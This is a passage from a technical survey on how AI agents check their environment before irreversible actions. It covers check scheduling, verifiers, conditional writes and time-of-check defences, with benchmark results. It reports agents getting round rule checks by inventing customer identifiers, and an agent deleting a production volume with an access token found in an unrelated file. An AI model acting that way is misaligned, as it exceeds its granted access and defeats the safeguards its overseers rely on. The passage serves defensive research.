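where V is the value of information, u is the note's average use per step, τ is how long the answer will remain useful and T − t is the number of steps left. The factor ξ is at most 1 and reduces the value of checks in some locations. The cost c is the number of actions the check takes.

For example, suppose the answers to two checks would each remain useful for 50 steps, and ignore ξ. The agent uses note A in one step out of ten, V is 0.2 and a check takes two actions, so the value is 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 / 2 = 0.5 per action. It uses note B in one step out of a hundred, V is 0.4 and a check takes one action, so the value is 0.4 × 0.01 × 50 / 1 = 0.2 per action. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent checks A but not B, even though a check is worth more for a single use of B.

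When a note is probably out of date, the software stops giving it to the model but continues to compare it with new observations. If the note turns out to be correct again, the software resumes giving it to the model. If the fact has changed, the software records the new value and keeps the old one in case the fact changes back.

### What the prices gained

Wu and colleagues tested the scheduler in a scripted text world where paths close, prices change and objects need delivering. The agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, received 26 notes and worked for 2,000 steps. Without any checks, it succeeded in 86% of the steps that used a correct note and 6% of those that used an outdated one.

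The main comparison was with eager re-checking, which checks the most doubtful note whenever the allowance permits. The table shows overall success on the steps where notes mattered.

| Method | Steps spent on checks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 51.1% |
| Eager, at most 12 check actions per 100 steps | 12.1% | 61.9% |
| ERRAND, same limit | 10.9% | 71.9% |
| Eager, no limit | 70.7% | 67.4% |
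| ERRAND, no limit | 11.0% | 71.4% |

Without a limit, eager re-checking used more than six times as many steps as ERRAND and still succeeded less often. Even when the software hid exactly the notes that were out of date, the agent succeeded in only 53.8% of the steps, because it still lacked the correct values.

In one example, the specification of a fuse changed at step 641. The eager agent had checked it at step 503 and then used up its allowance on other notes, so its delivery failed at step 720. With ERRAND, the agent went to the same location at step 690 to check something else and saw the new specification, so it delivered the right fuse at step 722.

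The choice of checks seems to matter more than their number. Wu and colleagues found that random, eager and regularly scheduled checks gave nearly the same success rate when each method used the same share of steps for checking. ERRAND did about 10 percentage points better than a version with the same beliefs but without its prices. The scheduler needs reasonable estimates of how likely each note is to be wrong. Replacing them with poorly calibrated estimates reduced success by 13 points, more than removing any other component.

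Wu and colleagues tested only small models, and with a model half the size, ERRAND's lead over eager re-checking shrank from 10 points to about 2. ERRAND also failed a stricter test they had planned, which required it to do better on two measures of success without using more resources, under at least two of three limits on checking. It did so under only one. Since the scheduler chooses the checks without consulting the language model, these results don't show that a model could judge sensibly by itself how much each check is worth.

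The free evidence is also less useful for irreversible actions. An agent that tries to walk down a closed path learns that the path is closed and loses a few steps. A storage agent that deletes volume 7 may learn that somebody was using it, but only after the database is gone. It needs free evidence from another source, such as a listing it requested for a different volume and that happens to include volume 7.

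The formula also undervalues checks before rare actions, because u is an average. If an agent deletes one volume in every thousand steps, u is 0.001, so the formula gives the check almost no value even just before the deletion. To protect irreversible actions with this formula, a designer would have to treat the next use as certain once the agent had decided to act.

### Remembering to look during other work

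A busy agent may fail to check even when there is no limit on how many checks it can make. Psychologists call the ability to remember to do something at the right moment *prospective memory*. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this ability in language-model agents with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its 81 deferred tasks is due. One task might be to take medicine at 21:00, and another to book an appointment when a slot opens.

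The agent sees some of the information only when it checks one of 11 channels, including a clock and an email inbox. Fifteen tasks become due because of something in a channel. To complete one, the agent must check the channel without being prompted, notice the relevant information and act at the right step.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models, the newest being GPT-5.4, in eight setups. With no extra help, the models averaged about 13 queries over the week. The table shows weekly averages for four other setups. The overall score, F1, rises with completed tasks and falls with missed tasks and wrong actions.

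| Setup | Queries | Hidden-channel tasks completed | Wrong actions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional reminders to consider looking | 16 | 10.0% | 22 | 65.1% |
| Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes | 25 | 15.8% | 61 | 57.8% |
| Several agents, with a coordinator choosing actions | 208 | 5.0% | 34 | 45.2% |
| Same agents and queries, with a majority vote | 208 | 16.7% | 82 | 37.2% |

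With optional reminders, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, much higher than the average. But the best average for hidden-channel tasks in any setup was 16.7%, or about 20 of 120 tasks completed.

The teams of agents checked more often, making more than two queries per step, but the coordinator still completed only 5% of the hidden-channel tasks. Majority voting completed more of them using the same queries, so the coordinator had probably received useful information and failed to act on it. But voting also led to far more wrong actions, and some of its successes may have come from acting more readily.

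Among the tests of busy agents, this one is closest to a hazard check because the agent has to look for an unannounced change. However, a missed task is usually a forgotten errand, and the score combines failures to look with failures to act. Liu and Gabriel also kept the amount of other work constant, so their results show that agents are poor at monitoring hidden channels during other activity, but not that the other activity causes the failures.

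### Instructions lost among other tasks

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, varied the amount of work by giving three models a writing task with a formatting instruction, such as to end with a given phrase, and adding other tasks to the same prompt. Software checked whether each response followed the instruction.

| Model | No added task | Five maths problems added | Five maths problems, prominent instruction and reminder |
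|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86% | 67% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 70% | 98% |

The decline was uneven. DeepSeek followed the instruction more often with three added maths problems than with one. The reminder's benefit is hard to measure exactly because the prompt with the reminder left out the original writing task. This gave the models less to do, which may help explain why they often followed the instruction more reliably than with no added task.

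The type of instruction mattered a great deal. When Mittal added one maths problem, DeepSeek's success at ending with the required phrase fell by 50 percentage points, but compliance with instructions to avoid certain words hardly fell. Each type had only six examples, so the individual figures are rough. The pattern makes sense, though, because the model must remember a closing phrase at one particular moment, while a ban on a word applies throughout the response.

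An instruction to re-read a volume before deleting it also applies at only one moment, so by analogy the agent may be more likely to forget it than a general ban on deletion. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion might help, although a similar reminder made little difference in the clinic test of *EnvOS*.

Formatting instructions may also have made the models worse at their other work. In Mittal's most dramatic result, o4-mini's maths accuracy fell from 93% to 27%. But the 93% was for single problems without a formatting instruction, and the 27% was for sets of three with one, so the drop could come from the instruction, the longer set, or both. The amount of work alone can't explain it, because accuracy was 54% with five problems.

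### Accuracy with a second task

Two other studies measured whether extra work makes models give more wrong answers. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave reasoning problems to five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and changed only how the problems were presented. Adding a keyword-counting task reduced accuracy on maths problems from 88% to 82%. Asking the models to remember three words made no clear difference on maths problems but reduced accuracy on analogy problems from 45% to 39%.

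Scattering the information lowered accuracy more. Each prompt contained several problems, but the model had to solve only one. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the sentences of all the problems together, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 90% to 55%, even though the prompt still contained all the necessary information. An agent that works on twenty volumes at once produces a similarly mixed record, with results about volume 7 scattered among results about the others. It might have trouble finding its latest reading of volume 7, or combining that reading with a message about the database.

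Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured the longest sequence of identical symbols that a model could usually count exactly, with and without a second task. When Claude Sonnet 5 also had to follow a chain of links, this length fell to 67% of its normal value. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it fell to 81% when the model also had to apply a rule to a grid. It fell to 91% when a prompt of similar length already supplied the answer to the grid task, so much of the effect may have come from the longer prompt.

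Most of the other combinations had no clear effect on counting. With the grid task, Sonnet 5 still counted nearly as far as usual but answered only 65% of the grid questions correctly. Because a model doing two tasks can lose accuracy on either one, measuring only one can miss the loss. Dai and Fan say their evidence for a shared limit covers only one kind of extra work in each of the two models.

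### Does a busy agent check less?

The experiments by Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, and Dai and Fan measured whether models followed instructions or gave correct answers. They don't show whether an agent with more to do will skip more hazard checks, because the models had no tools for looking at a changing environment and so had no checks to skip.

Mittal's results are the most relevant of the three because designers often ask for checks through instructions, and an agent that loses track of an instruction won't follow it. But his models had to remember the instruction while writing one long response. A language-model agent has the instruction in its context at every step, so it gets another chance to follow it just before the deletion. It may still fail, but the failure rate could be quite different.

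Extra work might increase checking, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested called tools more often in longer conversations. A busy agent could therefore check more overall but still skip the check before an irreversible action. Lower accuracy doesn't imply fewer checks, because an agent may read a volume again and misunderstand the result.

To test the inference directly, researchers could give an agent the same deletion with different numbers of unrelated tasks. They could add irrelevant text to the prompts with fewer tasks, so that context length didn't explain any difference. In some runs, they would attach a database to the volume shortly before the deletion. They would record separately whether the agent read the volume again and whether it stopped when it found the database.

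### When the steps run out

A limit on steps or time makes checking conflict more directly with finishing. Suppose the storage agent has ten steps left and ten volumes to delete. Each volume has a 2% chance of being in use, each deletion saves 10, and a check takes one step. The agent can delete all ten volumes without checking, or check each one first and delete about five.

| Choice | Expected value if a mistake loses 1,000 | Expected value if a mistake loses 20 |
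|---|---|---|
| Delete ten unchecked | −102 | 94 |
| Check and delete five | 49 | 49 |

When time is short, the agent should skip the checks if mistakes do little harm, but make them and leave half the work unfinished if mistakes do serious harm. If training or a test counts only deleted volumes, however, skipping the checks scores nearly ten and making them scores about five, regardless of how much a mistake loses. An agent can learn from such a score to skip its checks whenever time is short, even if it would make them when it had plenty of time.

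These experiments don't establish how often language-model agents do this. Nakayashiki varied the number of checks, and Wu and colleagues varied the share of steps that agents could use for checking, but neither tightened the deadline. The step limit in the clinic test of *EnvOS* was also the same in every condition.

ERRAND undervalues checks before irreversible actions when a deadline is near. Its formula gives checks less value as the end of a run approaches, because the agent will use each note fewer times. That works for deliveries, where an outdated note can cause no more failures once the run is over. But a deleted database is still missing after the run ends, so a check before an irreversible action should be worth as much on the last step as on the first.

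## Checks required before a state-changing action

An agent may forget to check its environment or check the wrong things, so it can be a poor judge of when to look. The designer can instead have the surrounding software run a check whenever the agent orders a certain kind of action. For the storage agent, the software could hold back every delete command until a check has passed. Designers usually require such checks for *state-changing actions*, which alter the environment, but not for actions that only read it.

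### Where deviations go with failure

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors matter more in state-changing actions than in other steps. It analysed runs on τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers by calling tools that read and change a database. State-changing actions, such as cancelling a booking, made up only 14% to 18% of the steps.

For each run, they counted the state-changing actions M and the reading actions N, and compared them with the counts M* and N* in a successful run of the same task. They then fitted a logistic regression:

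ln(odds of success) = β₀ + β₁·|M − M*| + β₂·|N − N*|

The table shows the factor by which the odds of success change with each additional deviation, which is e^β₁ for state-changing actions and e^β₂ for reading.

| Model | Airline, state-changing | Airline, reading | Shop, state-changing | Shop, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
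| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Each deviation in state-changing actions was associated with a drop in the odds of success of up to 96% on airline tasks and 92% on shop tasks. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. A 96% drop in the odds lowers an 80% success rate to about 14%, while a 19% drop lowers it only to about 76%.

These figures show an association, part of which comes from how τ-Bench scores tasks. The benchmark mainly compares the final database with the correct one, so an extra cancellation nearly always means failure, while an extra read doesn't change the database. Harder tasks may also cause both more deviations and more failures.

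The regression also doesn't show where an error began. If the storage agent skips the second listing and deletes volume 7, its run has one reading too few and one deletion too many, and the regression would attribute most of the error to the deletion. The counts also don't reveal some errors, such as cancelling the wrong booking instead of the right one. Still, there is good reason to put a check before the state-changing step, because that is the last point at which software can stop an error before it does damage, wherever the error began.

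### What SABER adds to an agent

SABER uses an auxiliary model, which can be another copy of the agent's own model, to do three things:

1. **Confirmation.** When the agent proposes a state-changing action, the auxiliary model describes it in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. Reading actions go ahead without a question.
2. **Reminders.** Before the action, the auxiliary model adds a short summary of the relevant rules to the context.
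3. **Context cleaning.** It divides the history into blocks, summarises them and retrieves only those most relevant to the user's latest message.

Cuadron and colleagues also corrected errors and vague instructions in τ-Bench. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with SABER, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3 → 63.3 | 45.3 → 62.6 | 51.3 → 56.0 |
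| Airline, corrected | 58.5 → 78.2 | 78.9 → 82.0 | 72.1 → 80.3 |
| Shop, original | 64.3 → 71.6 | 77.1 → 76.5 | 73.3 → 78.3 |
| Shop, corrected | 66.9 → 77.7 | 81.4 → 83.0 | 82.3 → 81.0 |

SABER did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, though the smallest differences could be chance. With Qwen3 on the corrected airline tasks, reminders and confirmation each added about 10 percentage points, and together they added about 20. On the corrected shop tasks, either one alone did slightly better than both together.

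The confirmation step asks the user, played in these tests by another language model, and doesn't read the database again. That works well when the agent has misunderstood what the user wants, a common problem in customer service. But suppose the storage agent's software asks the volume's owner, "I am about to delete volume 7, which no server is using. Shall I go ahead?" The owner may not know that a colleague attached a database at 14:12, and would probably say yes.

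### A second opinion on the same old listing

A designer might instead add a verifier, a second model that reads the agent's context and approves or blocks each deletion. At 14:20, the context contains the 14:00 listing and nothing newer about volume 7. It is the same text whether or not the colleague has attached the database, so

P(block | database attached) = P(block | nothing attached)

Suppose the agent is about to make 1,000 such deletions, and 20 of the volumes have come into use since the agent listed them. A verifier that blocks 10% of the deletions without requesting a new listing will on average stop 2 of the 20 harmful ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A more capable model, or a vote among five models, would be no better at telling harmful deletions from harmless ones. A verifier that requests a new listing can stop all 20 and let the other 980 through, though it will miss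 any volume that somebody starts using after the new listing.

A time stamp would show the verifier that a listing is twenty minutes old, but not which of the 1,000 listings are wrong. The verifier's best use of the time stamp is to order a new reading.

Reviewing the context can still catch other faults, such as an assumption the agent never verified, a fresh result it ignored or an instruction the deletion would violate.

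### What other designs inspect

Several other designs build checking into the agent's procedure. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) uses fixed rules to test commands and file edits. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has a model inspect the screen before each action. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) has the agent simulate the consequences of its actions. InfoSeeker, presented in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025), gathers information before planning.

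| Design | What triggers the check | What it inspects | Does it read the live environment? | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A shell command or file edit | Installed programs, the current file | Yes | The agent gets an error and has to try again |
| Screen verifier | A click, keystroke or command that can change something | The task, the action and a screenshot | Only as of the screenshot | The script stops, and an agent or a person takes over |
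| Simulation | Each step of a plan | The model's own predictions | No | The model revises the step |
| InfoSeeker | Each new round of planning | The results of test actions | Yes, before planning | Nothing, since it doesn't block actions |

### Fixed rules for commands and edits

Althoubi's command checker verifies that the shell can parse a command, that the program is installed and that the program's help text lists the options used. He tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 programs, after making four-fifths of the commands invalid. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically taking under 3 milliseconds per command.

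All the false alarms came from the option check, because the software failed to extract some real options from the help text. The other two checks flagged no valid commands but caught only half of the invalid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests letting those two block a command, while the option check only gives a warning. When the option check skipped one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and no more of the test errors were missed.

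His tests of file edits are closer to the problem of stale observations, because the file changes after the agent reads it and before the agent's edit arrives. When the agent gave the location by line number and the text had moved by one line, the edit damaged 99.1% of files without producing an error. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never changed the wrong place, because the software searched the current file for the quotation and refused the edit unless it found exactly one match. The quotation is in effect a copy of the old observation, which the software checks against the current file when it applies the edit.

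Exact matching is safe, but it completed only 17.6% of edits to files that had changed. Althoubi's more tolerant method completed about 51% of edits that changed one place in such a file, and it made one silent error in 8,320 trials across all his tests. After a refused edit, the agent has to read the file again and retry.

A command to delete volume 7 resembles an edit by line number, since it names a target without describing what the agent expects to find there. It would pass the command checks because the program exists and the syntax is correct. Althoubi states that his rules don't judge whether a valid command is harmful. A designer could require that description for deletions by having the agent state which attachments it expects, in this case none, and having the software compare that with a new listing.

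The errors in these tests were artificial. Althoubi also tried 42 commands and 9 edits from a real language model, all of which were valid, so the results don't show how often agents make such errors in practice.

### Checking the screen

Suh and colleagues study recurring computer tasks, such as filing expense reports, for which their system learns a reusable script. A script doesn't reconsider its plan at every step, so it may click in the wrong place when an unexpected window appears. Before each action that can change something, a vision-language model receives the task, the action, the reason for it, the steps already taken and a view of the screen. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether the action should run now, and the software calculates

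p_no = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The verifier blocks an action if p_no is at least the threshold θ, which was 0.78 in the tests. Lowering θ blocks more wrong actions but also more correct ones. To test the verifier, Suh and colleagues ran correct scripts from unexpected starting states, which produced 24 actions that it should block.

Of the two models tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting, but missed 17 of the 24 wrong actions. Qwen3.8-27B missed only 6, but interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs. With only 24 wrong actions, the true miss rate of Qwen3.8-27B could be from about 10% to 47%. A check typically took about 1.5 seconds.

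This design reads the live environment only if the screenshot is up to date. Suh and colleagues describe the input as the current observation, but their diagram shows the verifier reusing the script's most recent saved screenshot. If a window opens after that screenshot, the verifier has the same problem as one that reads the 14:00 listing. The design also doesn't cover commands sent directly to an online service, because these leave nothing on the screen to inspect. The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume used such a command.

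Suh and colleagues set the threshold on the assumption that wrongly blocking an action is worse than wrongly allowing one, provided that separate safeguards cover dangerous actions. The opposite is true of permanently deleting volume 7, where a wrong block loses 10 and a wrong approval loses 1,000. Such a deletion needs a lower threshold and a different default, since the software currently allows the action if the model's answer contains neither "yes" nor "no".

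### Simulating the consequences

In *SIMMER*, a language model writes complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, and software runs them in a simulated kitchen. Some errors stop the plan at once, such as trying to chop with no knife in hand. Lu and colleagues focused more on *latent failures*, which produce no error message. For example, a robot slices raw chicken and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board. Every step runs successfully, but the contamination can't be undone.

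Their remedy, *counterfactual foresight*, prompts the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, look for hazards and revise the action if necessary. The model never observes the kitchen while planning. The table compares this method with a plain prompt and with ReAct, a standard method that gives the agent an update on the kitchen after each step. All three use GPT-5.4.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without any failure |
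|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
| ReAct, with updates | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

Access to the environment made latent failures more common. The updates showed when an action was impossible but not when a board was contaminated. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions ReAct took to correct its plans created more opportunities for contamination. Checking the live environment therefore helps only if the check covers the condition that could cause the failure.

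Foresight reduced Claude Opus 4.6's latent failures by a similar proportion, from 1.06 to 0.30 per plan. Weaker models gained little. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B each still made an error in at least 99 of 100 plans.

Simulation can work in this kitchen because only the agent's actions change anything. The storage agent could use simulation to notice that its plan deletes a volume before copying the data to an archive. But a simulation that starts from the 14:00 listing will predict that volume 7 is still idle at 14:20, because it contains no information about the colleague.

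### Looking before making a plan

Before each plan, InfoSeeker prompts the model to choose actions that will test its assumptions about the environment. The agent carries out these actions, summarises the results and uses them to plan the task. In one test, a robot arm always ends up a fixed distance from the position the agent requests. The agent can discover this by trying a few movements and measuring where the arm goes.

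With Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker succeeded in 80% of these arm tasks, while the best of four other planning methods succeeded in 6%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 22% and 12%. InfoSeeker also did better when the agent had to discover what it was holding before building a single stack of blocks, but not when it had to build several stacks. On the single-stack task with Gemini, warning the other planners about the uncertainty raised their best result only to 28%, while InfoSeeker reached 62%. Fang and Ke's benchmark is small and hand-made, but it suggests that requiring an agent to check its environment can help more than warning it about uncertainty.

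InfoSeeker looks again only when it makes a new plan. If the storage agent investigates all twenty volumes at 14:00, plans the whole job and deletes volume 7 at 14:20, its information about that volume is 20 minutes old, as before. A designer would also need to require a check before each deletion and make the agent's investigations read-only.

### Delays, false alarms and blocked agents

Frequent checks slow an agent down, and their false alarms add up. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of valid actions, it will interrupt about 18% of runs that contain 20 checked actions. If the designer applies it only to the one irreversible action in each run, it will interrupt 1% of runs. Suh and colleagues still check reversible actions, because a click in the wrong window can spoil every later step and there may be no component that can undo the click.

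Whether a check's false alarms are acceptable depends on how much a mistake would lose. Suppose a check catches 75% of harmful deletions and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones. If 2% of deletions are harmful and each harmful deletion loses 1,000, the check prevents an average loss of 15 per deletion and forfeits about 1 in savings from the harmless deletions it blocks. If a harmful deletion loses only 20, the check prevents an average loss of 0.3 and still forfeits about 1, so the agent would do better without it.

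Blocking an action doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task safely. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-Bench with a system that blocked actions that broke the rules. It intercepted up to 94% of them, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21% of cases on simpler tasks, but recovery was close to zero on complex retail tasks. The checks also made conversations longer and used more computing power.

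*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cautions that this finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which checks raised the number of completed tasks by stopping actions that would have corrupted the database beyond recovery. The checks are short programs that test a tool call's arguments and the state of the database, so they can detect a change that is missing from the agent's context.

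A low completion rate is also less worrying when the blocked action is irreversible. If the software finds a customer database on volume 7, it should leave the volume alone.

The more serious problem in Sah's tests is that agents evaded the rules, mainly by inventing customer identifiers to pass a required identity check. A storage agent might similarly try another method after a refusal. The PocketOS agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, so a check built into the agent's own deletion tool might never have run. The storage provider can prevent this by putting the check in its own system, where it applies to every delete command.

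## Making the check and the action one step, and making actions undoable

An agent can shorten the check-to-action interval by checking again, but it cannot remove the interval by itself. Suppose the storage agent lists the attachments of volume 7, finds none, and spends five seconds producing the delete command. A colleague could attach a database during those five seconds. If the agent lists the attachments again first, the same thing could happen between the second listing and the deletion.

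Moving the check into the storage provider's system shortens the interval between the check and the deletion further, but some interval remains if the system reads the attachments and deletes the volume in separate operations. To remove it, the system has to do both in one *atomic* operation, which no other command can interrupt. The system then deletes the volume only if the condition holds at the moment of deletion.

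### A deletion with a condition

The usual method gives each record a version number that goes up with every change. For volume 7, it works like this:

1. At 14:00 the agent lists the volume. The result shows no attachments and version 41.
2. At 14:12 the colleague attaches the database, and the storage system raises the version to 42.
3. At 14:20 the agent sends the command "delete volume 7 if its version is still 41".
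4. The storage system compares 41 with 42 and refuses. The agent reads the volume again and finds the database.

If the colleague's attach command and the agent's delete command arrive at almost the same time, the system runs one first and the other fails. If the deletion runs first, the colleague gets an error before putting any data on the volume.

Programmers call this a conditional write. Processors have a similar instruction, compare-and-swap, for a single value in memory. On the web, a server can label each version of a resource, and a client can send the label back in an If-Match header. The server then rejects the request if the label is out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites similar features in Kubernetes, which manages software on groups of servers, and in Amazon's database DynamoDB.

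Under the re-check rule, an agent making a conditional deletion gains nothing by looking first. The storage system rejects the deletion whenever the hazard is present, so the agent can expect (1 − p)G without looking and (1 − p)G − c if it looks. At 14:20, with a loss of 1,000, an unconditional deletion is worth about −10, looking first about 8.8 and a conditional deletion about 9.8. The age of the listing still affects how likely the system is to reject the deletion, but not how likely the agent is to destroy a database.

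A condition can also stop an action that rests on a false assumption the agent never checked. The PocketOS agent's deletion command would have failed if it had required that no production server was using the volume, and if the provider's system had supported that condition. But somebody has to state the assumption, and the agent won't do that if it doesn't realize it is making the assumption.

### Which condition to test

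Zheng and colleagues compared several conditions for 16 operations, such as deleting a file, restarting a job and revoking access. They ran the operations on a real PostgreSQL database while a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as an added audit note, were harmless.

Writing without a check had unsafe effects in 45.5% of 3,520 scripted attempts. Checking first and writing in a separate step had them equally often, because the second program always made its change just after the check. In ordinary use, many changes would come before the check, which would catch them. The table shows the results when the database tested a condition as part of the write.

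| Condition | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0 | 100% | 29.0% |
| This record's version has not changed | 0 | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the operation safe still hold | 0 | 0% | 74.4% |

If a colleague only renames volume 7, its version still goes up, so the version condition blocks the deletion. The condition "no server uses this volume" would allow the deletion, but this kind of condition covers only the facts its designer thought to include. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, and the conditions blocked none of them. In a related simulation with Qwen3-4B, leaving out one part of the condition led to unsafe writes in 4.2% to 8.3% of decisions.

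For a permanent deletion, the version condition seems the better default. If somebody places a legal hold on volume 7 at 14:15, a version condition would catch it as long as the system stores the hold in the same record, but a condition about attachments would miss it. An unnecessary refusal means one more reading and another attempt, whereas a missed hazard could lose 1,000. The version condition works badly only if the record changes so often that nearly every attempt fails. Both conditions are quick to test, typically taking 0.10 milliseconds for the version and 0.19 for the facts in the PostgreSQL tests.

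The software, not the model, should supply the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model had written in its request, unsafe writes occurred in 4.9% of decisions across three small models. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. If the storage agent writes 42 instead of 41 by mistake, and the colleague's change then raises the version to 42, the numbers match and the system deletes the database. The models that copied the number reliably caused few such errors. When the software recorded the number at the time of the reading, there were no such errors.

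### Approvals that outlast what they approved

The same method can protect an action that waits for a person's approval. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which several coding sessions work on the same files. One session requested approval to write to a file. Before the write ran, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer revision. The system then confirmed that the first approval was still valid for that session, file and operation, but it never compared the file with the revision the first session had seen, so it overwrote the newer revision.

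This happened in one live run, so it shows that the fault is possible but not how common it is. In separate controlled tests, Zhang and colleagues tied each approval to a particular revision, which blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

For the storage agent, a manager would approve deleting "volume 7 at version 41", not just "volume 7". Without the version condition, a ten-minute wait for approval made the deletion not worth the risk, even right after a clear look. With it, a deletion at 14:30 is still worth about 9.7, even though the agent has no information newer than the 14:00 listing.

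### Where no condition is available

A browser agent normally can't freeze a page or make a click take effect only if, say, the price is still $500. *Atomicity for Agents* explains that scripts, timers and network responses keep changing the page while the agent plans, and that the browser treats the agent's clicks and keystrokes like any others.

The paper proposes two remedies that browsers could offer. One would briefly freeze the part of the page around the target. The other would let an agent submit a click with a precondition, such as the target's identity and position, and the browser would reject the click if the precondition no longer held. But the browser could check the precondition only against what the page shows, so if a shop has changed a price on its server and the page hasn't updated, only the server can reject the order.

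Physical actions have no equivalent of a version number. A robot can't check that its workspace is empty and move in one step, because no single system controls both the arm and the people who might walk in. A light barrier that cuts the power when somebody crosses it is a close substitute, but the arm still takes time to stop.

### Shortening the interval between tool calls

When the agent can't attach a condition to an action, it can still shorten the time between the check and the action. Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences on TOCTOU-Bench, the set of 66 AgentDojo tasks described earlier.

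In the first defence, a model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This only reduced the number of risky plans from 55 to 53. The tasks were so explicit that they left little room for a different plan.

The second defence was a monitor that stopped an agent when it was about to complete a risky sequence of tool calls and alerted the user. GPT-4o used the tools' descriptions to label each pair of calls that could form such a sequence. The monitor caught 25% of the risky sequences in the reference solutions and only 14% in the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these low rates to labelling the pairs without considering the user's request or the agent's plan.

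The third defence combined two calls into one tool, so the second ran immediately after the first without waiting for the model. In the Slack environment, this cut the average interval between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the interval fell 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, the number of runs with the fault fell from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance.

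Lilienthal and Hong describe fused calls as atomic, but the remaining 0.08 seconds shows that they are still two operations. Fusing also prevents the model from reading the first result before the second call. A fused tool that lists volume 7's attachments and then deletes the volume regardless would be faster but no safer. The designer has to make the tool delete the volume only if the list is empty.

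### Checking the screen again before a click

Agents that operate a browser or desktop have a longer interval between check and action, because a model has to interpret the page or screen before each action. *Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. While the agents were planning, the pages moved or covered a button, changed a value such as a price, or let a one-time code or similar step expire.

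All ten agents failed when values changed or steps expired. Three handled the layout changes because they selected a link or button by its identity rather than its screen position. If the button disappeared, their click usually failed instead of landing on something else. Naming the target works like a simple condition, but it doesn't help when the button stays the same and the price beside it rises.

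The paper's defence keeps a record of changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model plans. Just before the action, the software checks this record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This cut the interval between the check and the action from about 10 seconds, the assumed planning time, to 0.13 seconds, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

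The researchers added the defence to one of the ten agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced a fault without the defence, and none did with it. Warning the agent about page changes in the prompt made no measurable difference, since it still acted on its earlier view of the page. The test counted only wrong actions, so a cancelled purchase counted as a success even though the task was unfinished. The researchers acknowledge that harmless changes can cause unnecessary interruptions, and many real pages constantly refresh their advertisements.

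Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time from screenshot to action on a Linux desktop controlled by Claude Opus 4.6. Across ten tasks, it averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu's defence takes another screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one the model used. It checks a small square around the target separately from the rest of the screen, and compares the lists of open windows.

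This check took less than 0.1 seconds and caught all 180 visible changes. It caused no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

The defence missed almost every change that altered what a click would do without altering the picture. It raised an alarm in 1 of 45 such trials, and an unrelated animation triggered that alarm.

The table shows what the shorter intervals would be worth under the assumptions for volume 7, where hazards arrive at 0.001 per minute and a mistake loses 1,000. It also shows the chance of a relevant change on a busy page, where such changes happen once a minute on average.

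| Setting | Interval | Expected loss, volume 7 | Chance of a change, busy page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tool calls | 1.77 s | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| Fused tool calls | 0.08 s | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Browser, no check | about 10 s | 0.17 | 15% |
| Browser, check before acting | 0.13 s | 0.002 | 0.2% |
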